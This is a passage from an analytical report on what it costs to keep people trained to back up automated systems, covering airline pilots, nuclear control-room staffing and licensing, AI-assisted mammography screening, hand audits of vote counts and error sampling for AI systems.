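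### A partial rule with a five-year delay

In January 2009, a month before the Colgan crash, the FAA proposed a much broader rewrite of its airline training rules. A revised proposal in 2011 would have moved all flight training into simulators and training devices and changed the requirements for cabin crew and dispatchers. The FAA finalised only some of it in 2013.

The FAA held off on the full package because other new rules had raised the standard for new first officers, and it wanted to see their combined effect first. Finishing the package would also have delayed the stall training. Airlines had complained that the proposal was unclear and that its cost estimate was incomplete. In *Pilot Training Rule*, a statement he made as head of the FAA, Huerta said that focusing on rare but potentially catastrophic events would bring passengers the greatest safety benefit.

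The FAA also considered letting small airlines train captains once a year instead of twice, which would have saved money, but rejected the idea because less frequent training would defeat the purpose of the rule. It also refused to exempt small airlines or give them seven years to comply. It had data for 22 small airlines and expected the rule to cost more than 1% of yearly revenue at two of them.

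Airlines had until March 2019 to start most of the new training, ten years after the crash that prompted it. The delay was partly technical, because existing simulators, as commenters pointed out, lacked the data to reproduce a full stall, and the FAA needed a separate rule to upgrade them. In the meantime, the FAA relied partly on advice, including a non-binding 2013 safety alert that recommended airlines emphasise hand-flying where appropriate.

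### The second pilot as redundant staffing

Besides training pilots to keep up their skills, airlines carry a second pilot who serves partly as a standby. European rules require two pilots on every commercial jet and on any commercial aircraft with more than nine passenger seats. Both pilots have work to do, especially during take-off and landing, and each checks the other's decisions. During a quiet cruise on autopilot, however, much of the second pilot's value comes from being available if something goes wrong.

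The FAA's guide lists hourly pay and benefits for business jet pilots as $446 for a captain and $356 for a co-pilot, in 2018 dollars, so the co-pilot accounts for about 44% of the cockpit payroll. Airline pay scales differ, but the comparison with training would not change much.

| What the airline pays for | Share of pilot payroll |
|---|---|
| Extra practice under the 2013 rule | 0.2% to 0.4% |
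| All recurrent training | 2% to 7% |
| The second pilot | about 44% |

At $356 an hour, removing the second pilot from an aircraft that flies 3,500 hours a year would save about $1.2 million a year, or less than $5 per passenger on a two-hour flight with 150 passengers. An airline would probably save less, because airline pilots fly more hours than business-jet pilots and so cost less per hour. The airline would also need to pay for whatever replaced the second pilot.

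The risk that the remaining pilot collapses justifies much of this expense. *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) puts the probability of sudden and complete incapacitation among commercial pilots aged 55 to 65 at about one in a million. It gives no unit, but aviation medicine usually counts such events per flight hour. If every such event on a flight with 150 people aboard ended in a crash, the expected loss would be $1,350 an hour, valuing each life at $9 million. The second pilot costs about a quarter of that, and would be worth paying for even if 70% of the incapacitations ended safely without them. The expected loss would be lower with a younger pilot, whose risk is lower, or with an aircraft that could land itself reliably.

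### One pilot alone in the cruise

Aircraft manufacturers have proposed a smaller step than removing the second pilot, called "extended minimum-crew operations". Two pilots would handle take-off and landing together, but during the cruise one would fly alone while the other sleeps. "Single-pilot operations" would have only one pilot aboard for the whole flight. *Final report on stakeholder engagement* (Ferraiuolo, 2025) lists Airbus, Dassault and Embraer among the companies consulted, along with airlines' and pilots' associations. Neither the manufacturers nor the pilots' associations are neutral, because the manufacturers would gain an aircraft that costs less to operate and the associations represent people whose jobs are at stake.

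The saving comes from long flights. Rules on working hours limit how long two pilots can stay on duty, so airlines add a third or fourth pilot to let the others rest. If two pilots could take turns sleeping and stay on duty longer, the airline would not need the extra crew. On a 12-hour flight, removing one pilot at $356 an hour saves about $4,300.

Rutten and colleagues at the Dutch aerospace centre NLR assessed reduced crews for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). They found that these would leave most categories of an airline's operating costs unchanged but make training slightly more expensive. There would be no economic benefit unless regulators extended duty hours, and the researchers found no sign that this was planned. Manufacturers would have to pay for new systems to detect when a pilot has collapsed and keep the aircraft safe until the other pilot takes over.

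The study's main question was whether a flight with one pilot awake could be as safe as a flight with two. It drew on interviews, a pilot survey, earlier research and two simulator experiments, one with an Airbus A320 and one with an A350. It compared the two arrangements across events such as engine failure, a fuel leak and loss of cabin pressure, and concluded that equivalent safety "can currently not be demonstrated".

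The main reason is that a sleeping pilot is a slower and less capable standby than one who is awake in the next seat. People can remain groggy for up to 35 minutes after waking, and during that time the other pilot has to deal with any problem alone. Loss of cabin pressure leaves even less time. At 35,000 feet a person typically has 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness. The sleeping pilot would have to wake up, understand what is happening and put on a mask within that time.

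Noticing that the other pilot is unwell is also harder. In an older simulator study that Rutten and colleagues cite, pilots took an average of 90 seconds to notice that another pilot was subtly incapacitated. Rutten and colleagues found no instrument that could detect all forms of incapacitation as well as another pilot does. A flight attendant could check the cockpit every 15 minutes, but would notice a problem later than a second pilot would, and cargo flights may have no cabin crew.

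In the A320 experiment, 80% of crews reported high fatigue while one pilot flew alone, and several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep. In one scenario, a lone pilot chose the wrong diversion airport, and the crew corrected the mistake only after the other pilot came back. A second person who is available but asleep provides manual competence after a delay, but almost no oversight competence in the meantime.

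The experiments were small, and the manufacturers had not given the researchers details of the systems they planned to use, so the researchers could not judge how well those systems would compensate for a smaller crew. In the A320 experiment, sleep did not measurably harm crews' performance in handling an engine fire, but the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire started. The study therefore shows that nobody has yet proved reduced crews equally safe, but it does not prove that they are more dangerous. Its conclusions are the contractors' opinion and do not bind EASA.

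European rules already allow one pilot to take a "controlled rest" of up to 45 minutes while the other flies, followed by 20 minutes to recover before taking control again. The manufacturers' proposal would extend the time one pilot flies alone to about two and a half hours. Healthy pilots average just over two hours between toilet breaks, and the pilot flying alone could not leave the seat.

Removing the second pilot from the whole flight would have a further cost, not counted in an hourly saving, because Q would rise for every captain an airline needed. Airlines draw their captains from first officers, who learn beside a captain while doing useful work.

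## Nuclear control rooms: staffing and training rules as a cost benchmark

An American nuclear plant pays trainee reactor operators for 18 to 24 months before they can fill a control room position. Once qualified, they spend a much larger share of their working time in training than airline pilots do. Federal rules set how many operators must be on duty.

When a plant's instruments detect a dangerous condition, automatic systems do the most urgent task without the operators, inserting control rods to stop the nuclear reaction within seconds. But the fuel keeps producing heat, at first about 6% or 7% of full power, and the plant has to remove that heat for days. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania shut down automatically as designed, but a valve stuck open and cooling water escaped. The operators, misled by their instruments, thought the reactor held too much water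 and throttled the emergency supply, and about half the core melted.

Automatic shutdown solves only part of the problem, because cooling must continue after the reaction stops. Managing that cooling is one of Bainbridge's difficult cases. Much of a plant's standby spending pays for the ability to understand and control what happens after the shutdown.

### Getting a licence

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the US safety regulator, licenses each operator individually. A reactor operator may work the controls, and a senior reactor operator may also direct others who do so.

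According to an eligibility summary from the NRC, one way to qualify for reactor operator training is to have 18 months' experience at a nuclear plant, including six months on the site as a qualified non-licensed operator (someone who runs equipment outside the control room). The site's training programme then usually takes 18 to 24 months, and the NRC's written and practical exams take about two weeks. Someone who joins a plant with no experience therefore needs at least three years to get a licence.

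Q, the cost of qualifying one person, includes only the training programme, because non-licensed operators do useful work while they gain experience, much as first officers do. Wages alone bring Q to one and a half to two years of pay, whereas a pilot's type rating takes a few weeks.

Failing the exam adds to the cost. Under the federal licensing rules (eCFR, *Part 55—Operators' Licenses*), a candidate must wait two months to reapply after a first failure, six months after a second and two years after each later one.

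A licence covers only the plant that provided the training and lapses when the operator leaves that employer, so a plant that loses an operator cannot just hire a licensed replacement from a competitor. The NRC can waive the exams for someone who has recently run a comparable plant, but that person must first learn the new plant's procedures.

### Keeping a licence

Licences last six years, and operators have to requalify throughout. Each requalification programme lasts up to two years, and the next follows promptly. Operators must pass a written exam in each programme and an operating test every year.

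Part 55 lists 27 control tasks and emergencies that operators must practise. They must practise 12 of these every year, including starting up and shutting down the reactor, controlling its feedwater by hand, and handling a loss of coolant or electrical power. They must practise the other 15 every two years, including responding to a failed nuclear instrument and a faulty automatic control system. Operators can use a simulator to practise anything they do not do at the plant. If the NRC approves, a plant may replace the standard list with a programme it builds from an analysis of the operators' jobs. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Reactor Operator Licensing* describes power plants as using this approach.

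Most of the pilots in Casner and colleagues' experiment could not handle problems like a failed instrument. If operators lose skill at the average rate Tatel found, two years is a long time between rehearsals of such a failure, so the other training in between probably matters a great deal.

To keep a licence active, operators must also work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts (56 to 60 hours) every calendar quarter, a much heavier requirement than the airline pilots' 90-day rule on take-offs and landings. A shift counts only if the operator is responsible for the duties of a position that the plant's licence conditions require. Operators who fall short can return only after 40 hours of supervised work, including a full tour of the plant and the shift handovers.

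The requirement is lower for less hazardous reactors. Operators of research reactors and other reactors that generate no power need only four hours a quarter, and six supervised hours to return to duty.

These rules let a plant keep a fairly cheap reserve of licensed engineers and managers. Each can work 240 hours a year (60 a quarter) in the control room, and those hours cost little extra because somebody has to work those shifts anyway. One seat has room for about 36 such people, since a quarter has about 2,190 hours. The main cost is training. If ten people in the reserve each train for 300 hours a year, as full-time operators may, the total is about 1.7 FTE, less than a third of the cost of filling one more seat around the clock.

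### One week in six

*National Safety Month*, a page by the southeastern US power company Southern Nuclear, gives the best available figure for time spent on continuing training. Operators spend one week in the classroom and simulator for every five weeks of work, for as long as they hold their licence. In an 1,800-hour year, that is 300 hours, or about 17% of paid time, which is at least six times the share that airline pilots spend on recurrent training.

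The Southern Nuclear figure describes one company's practice. Part 55 prescribes exams and topics but no weekly hours, so a plant could in principle train its operators less, provided they kept passing and the NRC approved the programme. The figure also doesn't show that six weeks is the right interval. Six weeks is close to the monthly practice that fast-fading thinking skills might need, but Southern Nuclear's operators spend about three times as many hours as the earlier estimate for monthly practice.

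Some of those hours would be necessary even in a plant with no automation. Operators have to learn about changes to equipment and procedures, and Southern Nuclear's teams rehearse risky jobs on the simulator before doing them in the plant. The 17% is therefore an upper limit on the share of an operator's time spent on standby competence.

Training on this scale requires another crew. Control-room operators work as a team, and the licensing test covers how well a candidate works in one, so a plant has good reason to train whole crews together. While one crew is in class, the others have to cover its shifts. Five crews can cover a year if each works 1,752 hours. With six, each crew can work 1,460 hours on shift and train for the other 292. Training takes only 17% of each operator's time, but the sixth crew increases the number of operators by 20% because the extra people need training too.

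A plant can avoid hiring extra people by having its existing staff work longer. TMIA's *NRC to give fatigued nuclear workers some relief*, an old press report that a Three Mile Island watchdog group reposted, quotes a veteran operator at the St. Lucie plant in Florida: "So we sit here at minimum staff, and we work all these hours." The owner said that it more than met staffing requirements, and the NRC had no safety concerns. New rules, due in October 2009, were to require days off and breaks between shifts. Limits like these make it harder for a plant to avoid the cost of an extra crew through overtime, which tires its operators.

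### The minimum crew

After Three Mile Island, the NRC also began to set how many licensed people must be on site. In 1980 it told plants to keep a senior reactor operator in the control room at all times except during cold shutdown. This meant at least two senior operators on every shift, because the shift supervisor had to be free to walk around the plant. A post that must always be staffed therefore tends to need a second person. With one week in six spent in training, having that second senior operator on every shift costs a plant nearly six salaries.

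Dircks (1982), in *Proposed Rulemaking Concerning Staffing at Nuclear Power Plants*, then gave the NRC's commissioners two versions of a binding rule to choose from, one of which covered senior operators only. The rule that the NRC published in July 1983, Section 50.54(m), set minimum staffing levels for both operators and senior operators. It took effect at the start of 1984, according to the NRC's *Task HF1*.

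The minimums cover only part of the shift. The NRC's *Issue 175* notes that the minimums left out non-licensed staff, and that separate rules later added requirements for fire brigades and emergency staff. In 1986 the NRC encouraged plants to merge one senior operator's job with that of the shift technical advisor, an engineer who helps the crew diagnose problems. This saves a position but gives one person two roles during an accident.

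Critics think nuclear shifts are much too large. Devanney's opinion piece *Manning Madness* compares them with a 450-megawatt coal plant that ran with 14 people per shift. American nuclear plants rarely vary their output, handle no coal and move no fuel between refuelling outages. Devanney argues that ten people per shift, counting all staff, would be plenty and that three would be possible, with perhaps 20 more people working daytime hours at each site.

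*Minimum Shift Complement*, by Dolecki and McRobbie, describes how Canada sets minimum shift staffing at nuclear plants. A plant must analyse what its staff would have to do after any credible accident, then validate that the crew can control the reactor, cool it and contain its radioactive material. The paper calls adequate staffing an essential safety barrier.

Devanney counts the work on an ordinary day, while the Canadian analysis counts the work in the worst accident the plant must be able to survive. If Devanney is right about the ordinary day, most of a nuclear shift is standby capacity. His comparison with coal does not show whether a nuclear plant needs that many people for accidents, because a coal furnace, unlike a reactor, does not need days of cooling after it shuts down.

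### The yearly cost for one reactor

A hypothetical 1,000-megawatt reactor keeps two senior operators and two reactor operators on duty at all times. It produces 90% of its maximum output, or about 7.9 million megawatt-hours a year. Each licensed operator or trainee costs an assumed $200,000 a year in pay and benefits.

*Factors Affecting Hiring and Retaining the Nuclear Workforce* (Marler and Heler, 2023), a study for the Idaho National Laboratory, found that turnover among plant operators rose from 4.1% in 2020 to 5.2% in 2021 and 7.0% in 2022. At that rate, an operator stays about 14 years on average, and the reactor in this example, which has about 23 licensed operators, loses 1.6 a year. It has to pay a trainee for 18 to 24 months to replace each one.

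| Part of the cost | FTE | Cost per year | Cost per megawatt-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filling four seats | 19.5 | $3.9 million | $0.49 |
| Continuing training, one week in six | 3.9 | $0.8 million | $0.10 |
| Training replacements | 2.5 to 3.3 | $0.5 to $0.7 million | $0.06 to $0.08 |
| Total | 25.8 to 26.6 | $5.2 to $5.3 million | $0.66 to $0.68 |

The plant pays for about one hour of operator training for every three hours operators spend at the controls. Replacing operators costs nearly as much as keeping current ones in practice, whereas an airline spends less per year on a pilot's type rating than on recurrent training.

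The turnover figure could be too high, because it includes non-licensed operators and comes from a year when many Americans were changing jobs. It could also be too low, because it counts only people who left the company, and operators who move to office jobs at the same plant must also be replaced. Replacements would take 1.4 FTE at the 2020 rate with the shorter course, and 4.9 FTE with the longer course at the 10.4% rate that Marler and Heler report for 2022 at companies outside the large fleets.

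Companies try to limit these losses with extra pay. Marler and Heler list pay for licences or particular skills among the retention measures that personnel managers used most often. This pay is part of the standby cost, and a plant that has spent two years training someone has a strong reason to offer it.

The table leaves out simulators and instructors, which may cost more than the operators' own training hours. Five instructors at $200,000 each would add $1 million a year, or about 13 cents per megawatt-hour. Plants also have to replace instructors, whose turnover was 8.7% in 2022, higher than the operators'. However, licensed operators account for only part of a training department's cost, because the rules reproduced by FindLaw also require training programmes for non-licensed operators, maintenance staff and instrument technicians.

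Nuclear simulators are also harder to share than aircraft simulators. An airline can rent time on any suitable A330 simulator, but a plant's simulator normally copies its own control room. If candidates use it for the control tasks required before they apply for a licence, it must model the reactor's most recent fuel load. The owner must test it throughout its life and correct any differences from the real plant. A site with one reactor therefore spreads these costs over a couple of dozen operators, while a site with two identical reactors can spread them over twice as many.

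Still, these costs are small compared with the value of the electricity. If power sells for $40 per megawatt-hour, the example reactor earns $960,000 on a day at full output. The sixth crew therefore covers the $0.8 million for continuing training if it prevents one lost day a year. This doesn't count the benefits of avoiding an accident.

### Fewer operators for new reactors

Twelve small reactors of 75 megawatts each on one site would have a combined output slightly below that of the large reactor. If each needed its own four seats, the site would need about 280 operators, at a cost of nearly $8 per megawatt-hour. One crew of four running all twelve from a single control room would cost about 65 cents per megawatt-hour. Developers of small reactors therefore have far more to gain from smaller crews than owners of existing plants do.

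The NRC has already agreed to smaller crews for NuScale, an American developer of small reactors that share a control room. A new plant usually seeks smaller crews through an exemption from 50.54(m). According to the NRC's *FAQs for New Reactor Operator Licensing*, the plant can formally request the exemption only once it has an operating licence, though it can submit the evidence earlier. The evidence must include an analysis of the operators' tasks and tests of the proposed crew's performance. Much of the cost of a smaller crew therefore comes before the plant opens, in design work and simulator trials.

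The NRC's new chairman, Ho Nieh, has called exemptions "inefficient" and "not predictable", according to POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. A new set of rules, Part 53, offers an alternative to exemptions, which the NRC (2026) announced in March 2026 as a faster, simpler and more cost-effective route for advanced reactors. Part 53 is optional, and the older licensing routes remain, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026).

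Part 53 has no standard minimum crew. The applicant proposes one that suits the design and the operators' workload, and the plant must then follow the staffing plan the NRC approves. The applicant must also explain how operators will get engineering help in situations their procedures and training do not cover. According to the NRC's *10 CFR Part 53, Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Commercial Nuclear Plants*, this arrangement can replace a dedicated shift technical advisor.

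The larger change is that operators at some plants do not need individual licences. eCFR's *General staffing, training, personnel qualifications, and human factors requirements* divides plants into two classes. If a plant depends on human action to deal with accidents, the NRC licenses its operators individually. The designs of "self-reliant-mitigation" plants meet the safety criteria without relying on human action in the accidents that the safety analysis covers, according to the law firm Perkins Coie. Staff at these plants can work as "generally licensed reactor operators", who hold a licence under the rule itself. The plant must run its own training, examination and proficiency programmes for them, according to the text on CustomsMobile, a website that reprints regulations.

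Plants already write about nine in ten initial licensing exams and run the yearly tests of existing operators, so a general licence removes less oversight than it may seem to. But NRC examiners approve those initial exams and conduct every initial operating test. Under a general licence, the employer decides whether each person is competent, even though it saves money when training is shorter. The NRC can still inspect the programmes, and the quality of those inspections will matter more.

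The argument for the change is that a plant should not pay to maintain skills that its safety does not depend on. Three Mile Island gives this argument some support, since the operators there made the accident worse by intervening. The American Action Forum, a think tank, adds that only two reactors started operating in nearly 40 years under the previous licensing process. That is weak evidence about crews, because the process covers everything from siting to construction, and a reactor can be late for many reasons unrelated to operators.

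The case against the rule is that a design can be self-reliant in every accident its engineers considered and still need people in one they did not, such as a fault in the passive cooling combined with a misleading instrument. By Bainbridge's argument, each remaining crew member would need more training, but the rule gives their employer grounds to provide less.

Nobody yet knows how much money the new approach saves. Operators under a general licence still need training and exams, so the saving depends on how short a training programme and how small a crew the NRC accepts. Part 53 is too new for anyone to have built and run a plant under it, and its staffing plans rest on design analysis and simulation.

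The rules for existing plants may also change. Executive Order 14300, issued in May 2025, told the NRC to complete a wholesale revision of its regulations within 18 months, by late November 2026. The NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300* included a planned proposal affecting Part 55, the operator licensing rules, among others. In September 2026 the NRC proposed a broad overhaul of reactor licensing and oversight that would cover existing plants, according to *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026). The requirements for shifts, requalification and exams were still in force as of 16 July 2026, and a proposal does not change them until the NRC issues a final rule.

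Even a large cut in training would save an existing plant little. If the example reactor halved its continuing training to one week in twelve, it would need about two fewer operators and save roughly $425,000 a year in wages, which is less than half a day's revenue at full output.

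## Running manual work in parallel with the automated system

Pilots and reactor operators get much of their practice in simulators. An organisation can also keep people in practice by having them do some of the real work a machine normally does. The cost of this parallel manual operation is the lost-output term, m × d, in the cost formula. Unlike simulator sessions, parallel operation also lets the organisation check the machine's output.

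People can do all of the work that the machine does, a sample of it, or none until the machine fails.

| Manual work | Check on the machine | Ability to do the work by hand |
|---|---|---|
| All cases | Every result | Enough people in practice for the full volume |
| A random sample | The error rate, but few of the individual errors | A few people in practice |
| None until an emergency | None | Whatever current and former staff remember |

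### Two readers for every mammogram

In European breast screening programmes, two radiologists normally read every mammogram, because a single reader misses some cancers. A programme that adopts AI has to decide whether to keep the second reader. If it keeps both readers working in parallel with the AI, it gives up the reading time it would save by dropping one.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial that measured this saving. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers assigned 105,934 women to either standard double reading or reading with AI support. In the AI group, software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each examination that scored up to 9, and two read each that scored 10, which made up 7.2% of the total. The software also marked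 suspicious areas on the higher-risk images, but the researchers told radiologists to look at each image before switching the marks on.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) answered the main question, whether AI-supported screening would miss more cancers, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. Interval cancers are those that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. Sensitivity is the share of all cancers that screening found.

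| | AI support, mostly one reader | Two readers, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports a 12% fall in interval cancers, from 93 to 82. The 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the trial does not show that AI support reduces interval cancers. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%, and the upper limit of 18% was just within that. The evidence that AI support finds more cancers at screening is stronger.

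This is good evidence that most mammograms need only one human reader if that reader has this software. However, no group in the trial had both AI support and two readers for every woman, so the trial cannot show how many more cancers a second reader would have found.

The AI group needed 48,444 fewer readings, a cut of 44.2%. The trial's researchers estimate that a radiologist reads about 50 examinations an hour, according to the radiology news site Health Imaging, so the cut saved about 970 hours, or 0.54 FTE. Sweden screens about a million women a year. At the trial's rates, keeping the second reader for all of them would take about 18,400 hours a year, or roughly 10 FTE. If a radiologist costs $150 an hour, that is $2.8 million a year, or less than $3 per woman.

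Keeping the second reader could cost less than the wages suggest, because a programme that drops that reader has to pay for the software. Hernström and colleagues said that whether the saving is cost-effective depends on the price of the AI system, and that economic analyses were under way. The true cost could also be higher than the wages, because Sweden is short of breast radiologists, who could spend those hours treating patients.

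The second reader spends most of their time on images that almost never show cancer. Among the first 80,000 women in the trial, radiologists found six cancers in the 30,464 AI-group examinations that scored 1 to 7. Even a single reader therefore spends about 100 hours on these images for each cancer found, and if Bainbridge is right, few people can stay alert through that.

Double reading also keeps enough radiologists in practice to manage without the software. The AI group needed 1.15 readings per woman, compared with 2.07 under double reading. A programme that cut its reading staff to match could do only 56% of the readings that double reading requires. If the software failed for a long time, the staff could read every mammogram once but not twice. During the trial, a software fault left 342 examinations without an AI analysis, so radiologists read them the standard way. This was easy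 to arrange because the same radiologists were still double-reading the other half of the trial's mammograms.

The trial also provides little evidence about skill decay, because radiologists rolled a die before each session to decide which group's images they would read, and so regularly worked without AI. The trial cannot show whether they would still read as well without AI after years of using it for every image, a concern raised by the fall in Polish colonoscopy detection rates.

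Eleven of the 16 radiologists each read more than 5,000 examinations a year, which is about 100 hours' work. With 44% fewer readings, a programme must either give each radiologist less practice or keep fewer radiologists. Newcomers may lose the most. The trial allowed only radiologists with more than two years' experience to read alone, whereas under double reading a newcomer can do useful work alongside an experienced colleague, as a first officer does. Lund University says that many Swedish regions have started to introduce AI-supported screening.

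### Checking vote counts by hand

Many US counties count paper ballots by machine and then check a sample by hand. This costs far less than counting every ballot both ways, and officials can calculate in advance how large the sample has to be.

In a risk-limiting audit, officials set the largest acceptable chance that a wrong result will escape a full hand count. Verified Voting, an organisation that promotes election audits, calls this the risk limit. Colorado's is 9%, according to the encyclopedia article *Risk limiting audit*. Officials count more ballots when a race is close, according to the Brennan Center for Justice's *Risk-Limiting Audits in Arizona*. If the sample differs too much from the machine count, they continue until the evidence is strong enough or they have counted every ballot.

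A closer race needs a larger sample because fewer misread ballots could change its result. Suppose the machine count shows a candidate winning by 2% of the ballots. One misread ballot can change the margin by at most two votes, by giving the loser's vote to the winner. If the result is wrong, the machines must have misread at least 1% of the ballots. The chance that a random sample of n ballots misses all of them is at most 0.99 to the power n, which falls below 5% at 299 ballots. The table repeats the calculation for other margins in a large election.

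| Reported margin | Smallest share of ballots misread if the result is wrong | Ballots to check for a 5% risk limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 1% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 0.25% | 1,197 |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 5,990 |

A margin ten times narrower needs a sample about ten times larger. These figures are minimums because they assume the sample contains no discrepancies.

Sampling saves little staff time in a small, very close contest. *Risk limiting audit* gives an example with 4,000 ballots and a margin of four votes (0.1%). Two misread ballots could wipe out that lead, so officials must check about 3,000 to be reasonably sure of finding at least one of the two. That takes 50 to 100 staff hours, compared with 70 to 130 for counting all 4,000.

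In most contests, however, audits are cheap. Arapahoe County in Colorado spent about $500 in November 2017 to retrieve and check 516 of roughly 93,000 ballots, according to Verified Voting. That is about $1 per ballot checked and half a cent per ballot cast. The $500 excludes overheads such as storing the ballots in order, and the cost of developing the audit software, which other counties can now use for free.

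Wyoming required counties to hand count a fixed share, 5%, of the ballots cast for certain offices in 2026. Wyoming Public Radio's *23 counties confirm machine tabulator accuracy after hand count audit* (2026) reports costs from nearly $70 in Crook County, which used two counters, to about $500 in Albany and Washakie. A fixed share is easy to budget for but doesn't change with the margin. Pennsylvania counties must recount at least 2% of ballots or 2,000, whichever is fewer, and they also take part in a risk-limiting audit, according to the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Department of State Begins Risk-Limiting Audit of 2026 General Election* (2026).

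Auditors can also sample whole batches of ballots instead of single ones, but each batch checked then provides less evidence. In a 2008 audit in Marin County, California, officials counted six of eight batches by hand. Hall (2009) calculated in *Risk-Limiting Audits in California* that if one batch had overstated the margin, this sample would have had a 25% chance of missing it. The audit took nearly two days and cost $1,501.

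### The rule of three

An organisation can use the same arithmetic to check an AI system that processes claims or sorts documents. If the system makes an error in one case out of 1,000, the chance that 3,000 random cases contain no errors is 0.999 to the power 3,000, or about 5%. So if people check 3,000 random cases and find no errors, the organisation can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1 in 1,000.

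Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the upper limit is about 3 divided by the number of cases checked. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. The rule applies only if the sample contains no errors. With a single error in 3,000 cases, the limit rises to about 1 in 630.

An organisation needs to check a sample of about 3,000 cases whether the system handles 100,000 a year or ten million. If each check takes 15 minutes, the work takes 750 hours, or 0.42 FTE. The cost of checking therefore becomes a smaller share of payroll as volume grows.

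The cases that reviewers check have to be chosen at random. If reviewers see only the cases the system marks as doubtful, they learn nothing about the errors it makes with high confidence. The reviewers also have to be accurate. In Campbell County, Wyoming, auditors found ten discrepancies and traced all of them to the people counting by hand. If reviewers miss half of the machine's errors, finding none in 3,000 cases supports an upper limit on the error rate of only 1 in 500.

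A system that handles ten million cases a year and gets 1 in 1,000 wrong still makes 10,000 errors, and the sample that people check includes hardly any of them. To show that a disastrous error happens less than once in 100,000 cases, people would have to check 300,000. A sample also covers only the version of the software in use at the time, so each new version needs a new sample.

### Norsk Hydro's return to manual work

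The Norwegian aluminium company Norsk Hydro had to fall back on manual work without warning. On 19 March 2019, ransomware, a program that encrypts files so that criminals can demand payment for unlocking them, spread through its network. The attack affected 22,000 computers at 170 sites in 40 countries, according to DNV's *The Norsk Hydro cyberattack*. The company cut off its IT systems to keep the attackers out and switched to manual operation "as far as possible", as Meyer (2019) reported that day in *Aluminum Giant Norsk Hydro Targeted by 'Extensive Cyber-Attack'*.

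Staff took old manuals out of filing cabinets, and Hydro called in retired employees who knew how to do the work without the computers. Bainbridge had warned about this dependence on former manual operators. The retirees cost Hydro nothing until it needed them. But a company can rely on retirees only while they are alive, willing and able to remember the work, and later retirees may never have done it by hand.

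Hydro says that four of its five business areas, including the one that produces primary metal, kept production close to normal through labour-intensive workarounds. But the fifth, Extruded Solutions, was producing at only 70–80% after a week, and its Building Systems unit was almost at a standstill, according to a company update quoted in Security Affairs' *Norsk Hydro estimates losses between $35M*.

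Extruded Solutions may have lost more computers than the other divisions or depended more on them to handle orders, so the difference between them is not good evidence that the others had kept more manual competence. Hydro's staff also took over planning and record-keeping from computers, not the physical work of the heavy machinery. The case therefore provides little evidence of how well people could take over a task that a machine had performed for decades.

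Hydro estimated that the first week cost 300–350 million Norwegian kroner ($35–41 million). In its final report for 2019, it estimated the cost at 650–750 million kroner, mainly from lost sales, and it later put the figure at about 800 million, according to BTW Media, a technology news outlet. If these estimates are comparable, more than half of the loss came after the first week, when most of the company's operations were already running at normal capacity.

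A permanent reserve of staff could easily have cost Hydro as much as it lost. If an employee costs a million kroner a year, 800 million kroner would pay for 40 people for 20 years, or fewer than one person for every four affected sites. Hydro also recognised 712 million kroner in insurance compensation over 2019 and 2020, so its insurers paid for most of the loss. These figures exclude costs to its customers and suppliers.

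### Sending work to people on purpose

Hydro found out how much its staff and retirees could do by hand only when it needed them. An organisation can instead give people some of the machine's work while the machine is running. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), researchers at Google DeepMind, suggest this in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a proposal for how AI agents should hand tasks to each other and to people. The system would occasionally assign a person a task it would otherwise give to an AI agent, to maintain that person's skills. The researchers accept that this makes the work slightly less efficient.

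Tomašev and colleagues apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents. They argue that people who no longer do the routine work eventually become unable to judge the results of tasks they delegate. They also suggest that experts explain their judgements in detail or describe in advance how a decision might fail, so that experts do not approve results without thinking.

For junior staff, Tomašev and colleagues propose a system that tracks each person's skills and assigns tasks slightly beyond what they can already do. The AI agent would help at first and then gradually withdraw. They prefer this to having juniors watch AI agents work. The idea is plausible, but they did not test it and do not say what share of the tasks people would need.

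Checking and training need different cases. The rule of three requires a random sample, and most randomly chosen cases are easy. Learners benefit more from difficult cases, but the error rate on those is a poor guide to the overall rate. An organisation that wants to use the same hours for both has to set aside some of the work for random checks and choose the rest for its training value.

How people check the machine also matters. Someone who reviews and approves its answer, like a programmer reviewing AI-written code, practises oversight but gets little practice at producing an answer. Pennsylvania's officials count the ballots themselves and then compare the totals, which exercises both skills. The radiologists in MASAI similarly read each image before switching on the software's marks.

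Even when people do every sampled case by hand, a sample large enough for checking may give very few of them enough practice to maintain their skills. Suppose an AI system handles a million cases a year that would each take a person 15 minutes, or 139 FTE in total. The table uses the earlier estimate of 96 hours of practice per person per year for skills that require monthly sessions.

| Cases done by hand each year | Share of all cases | Cost in FTE | People kept in practice | Share of the full volume they could handle |
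|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.3% | 0.4 | 8 | 6% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 1.4 | 26 | 19% |
| 53,300 | 5.3% | 7.4 | 139 | 100% |

A sample of 3,000 cases is enough to show that the error rate is probably below 1 in 1,000, but it keeps only eight people in practice, and they could do only 6% of the work if the system failed. Sharing the sample among all 139 people would not help, because each would get about five hours of practice a year, less than half the lowest earlier estimate of what they need. To keep full capacity, the share of cases done by hand must equal the share of paid time each person needs for practice, which is 5.3% here.

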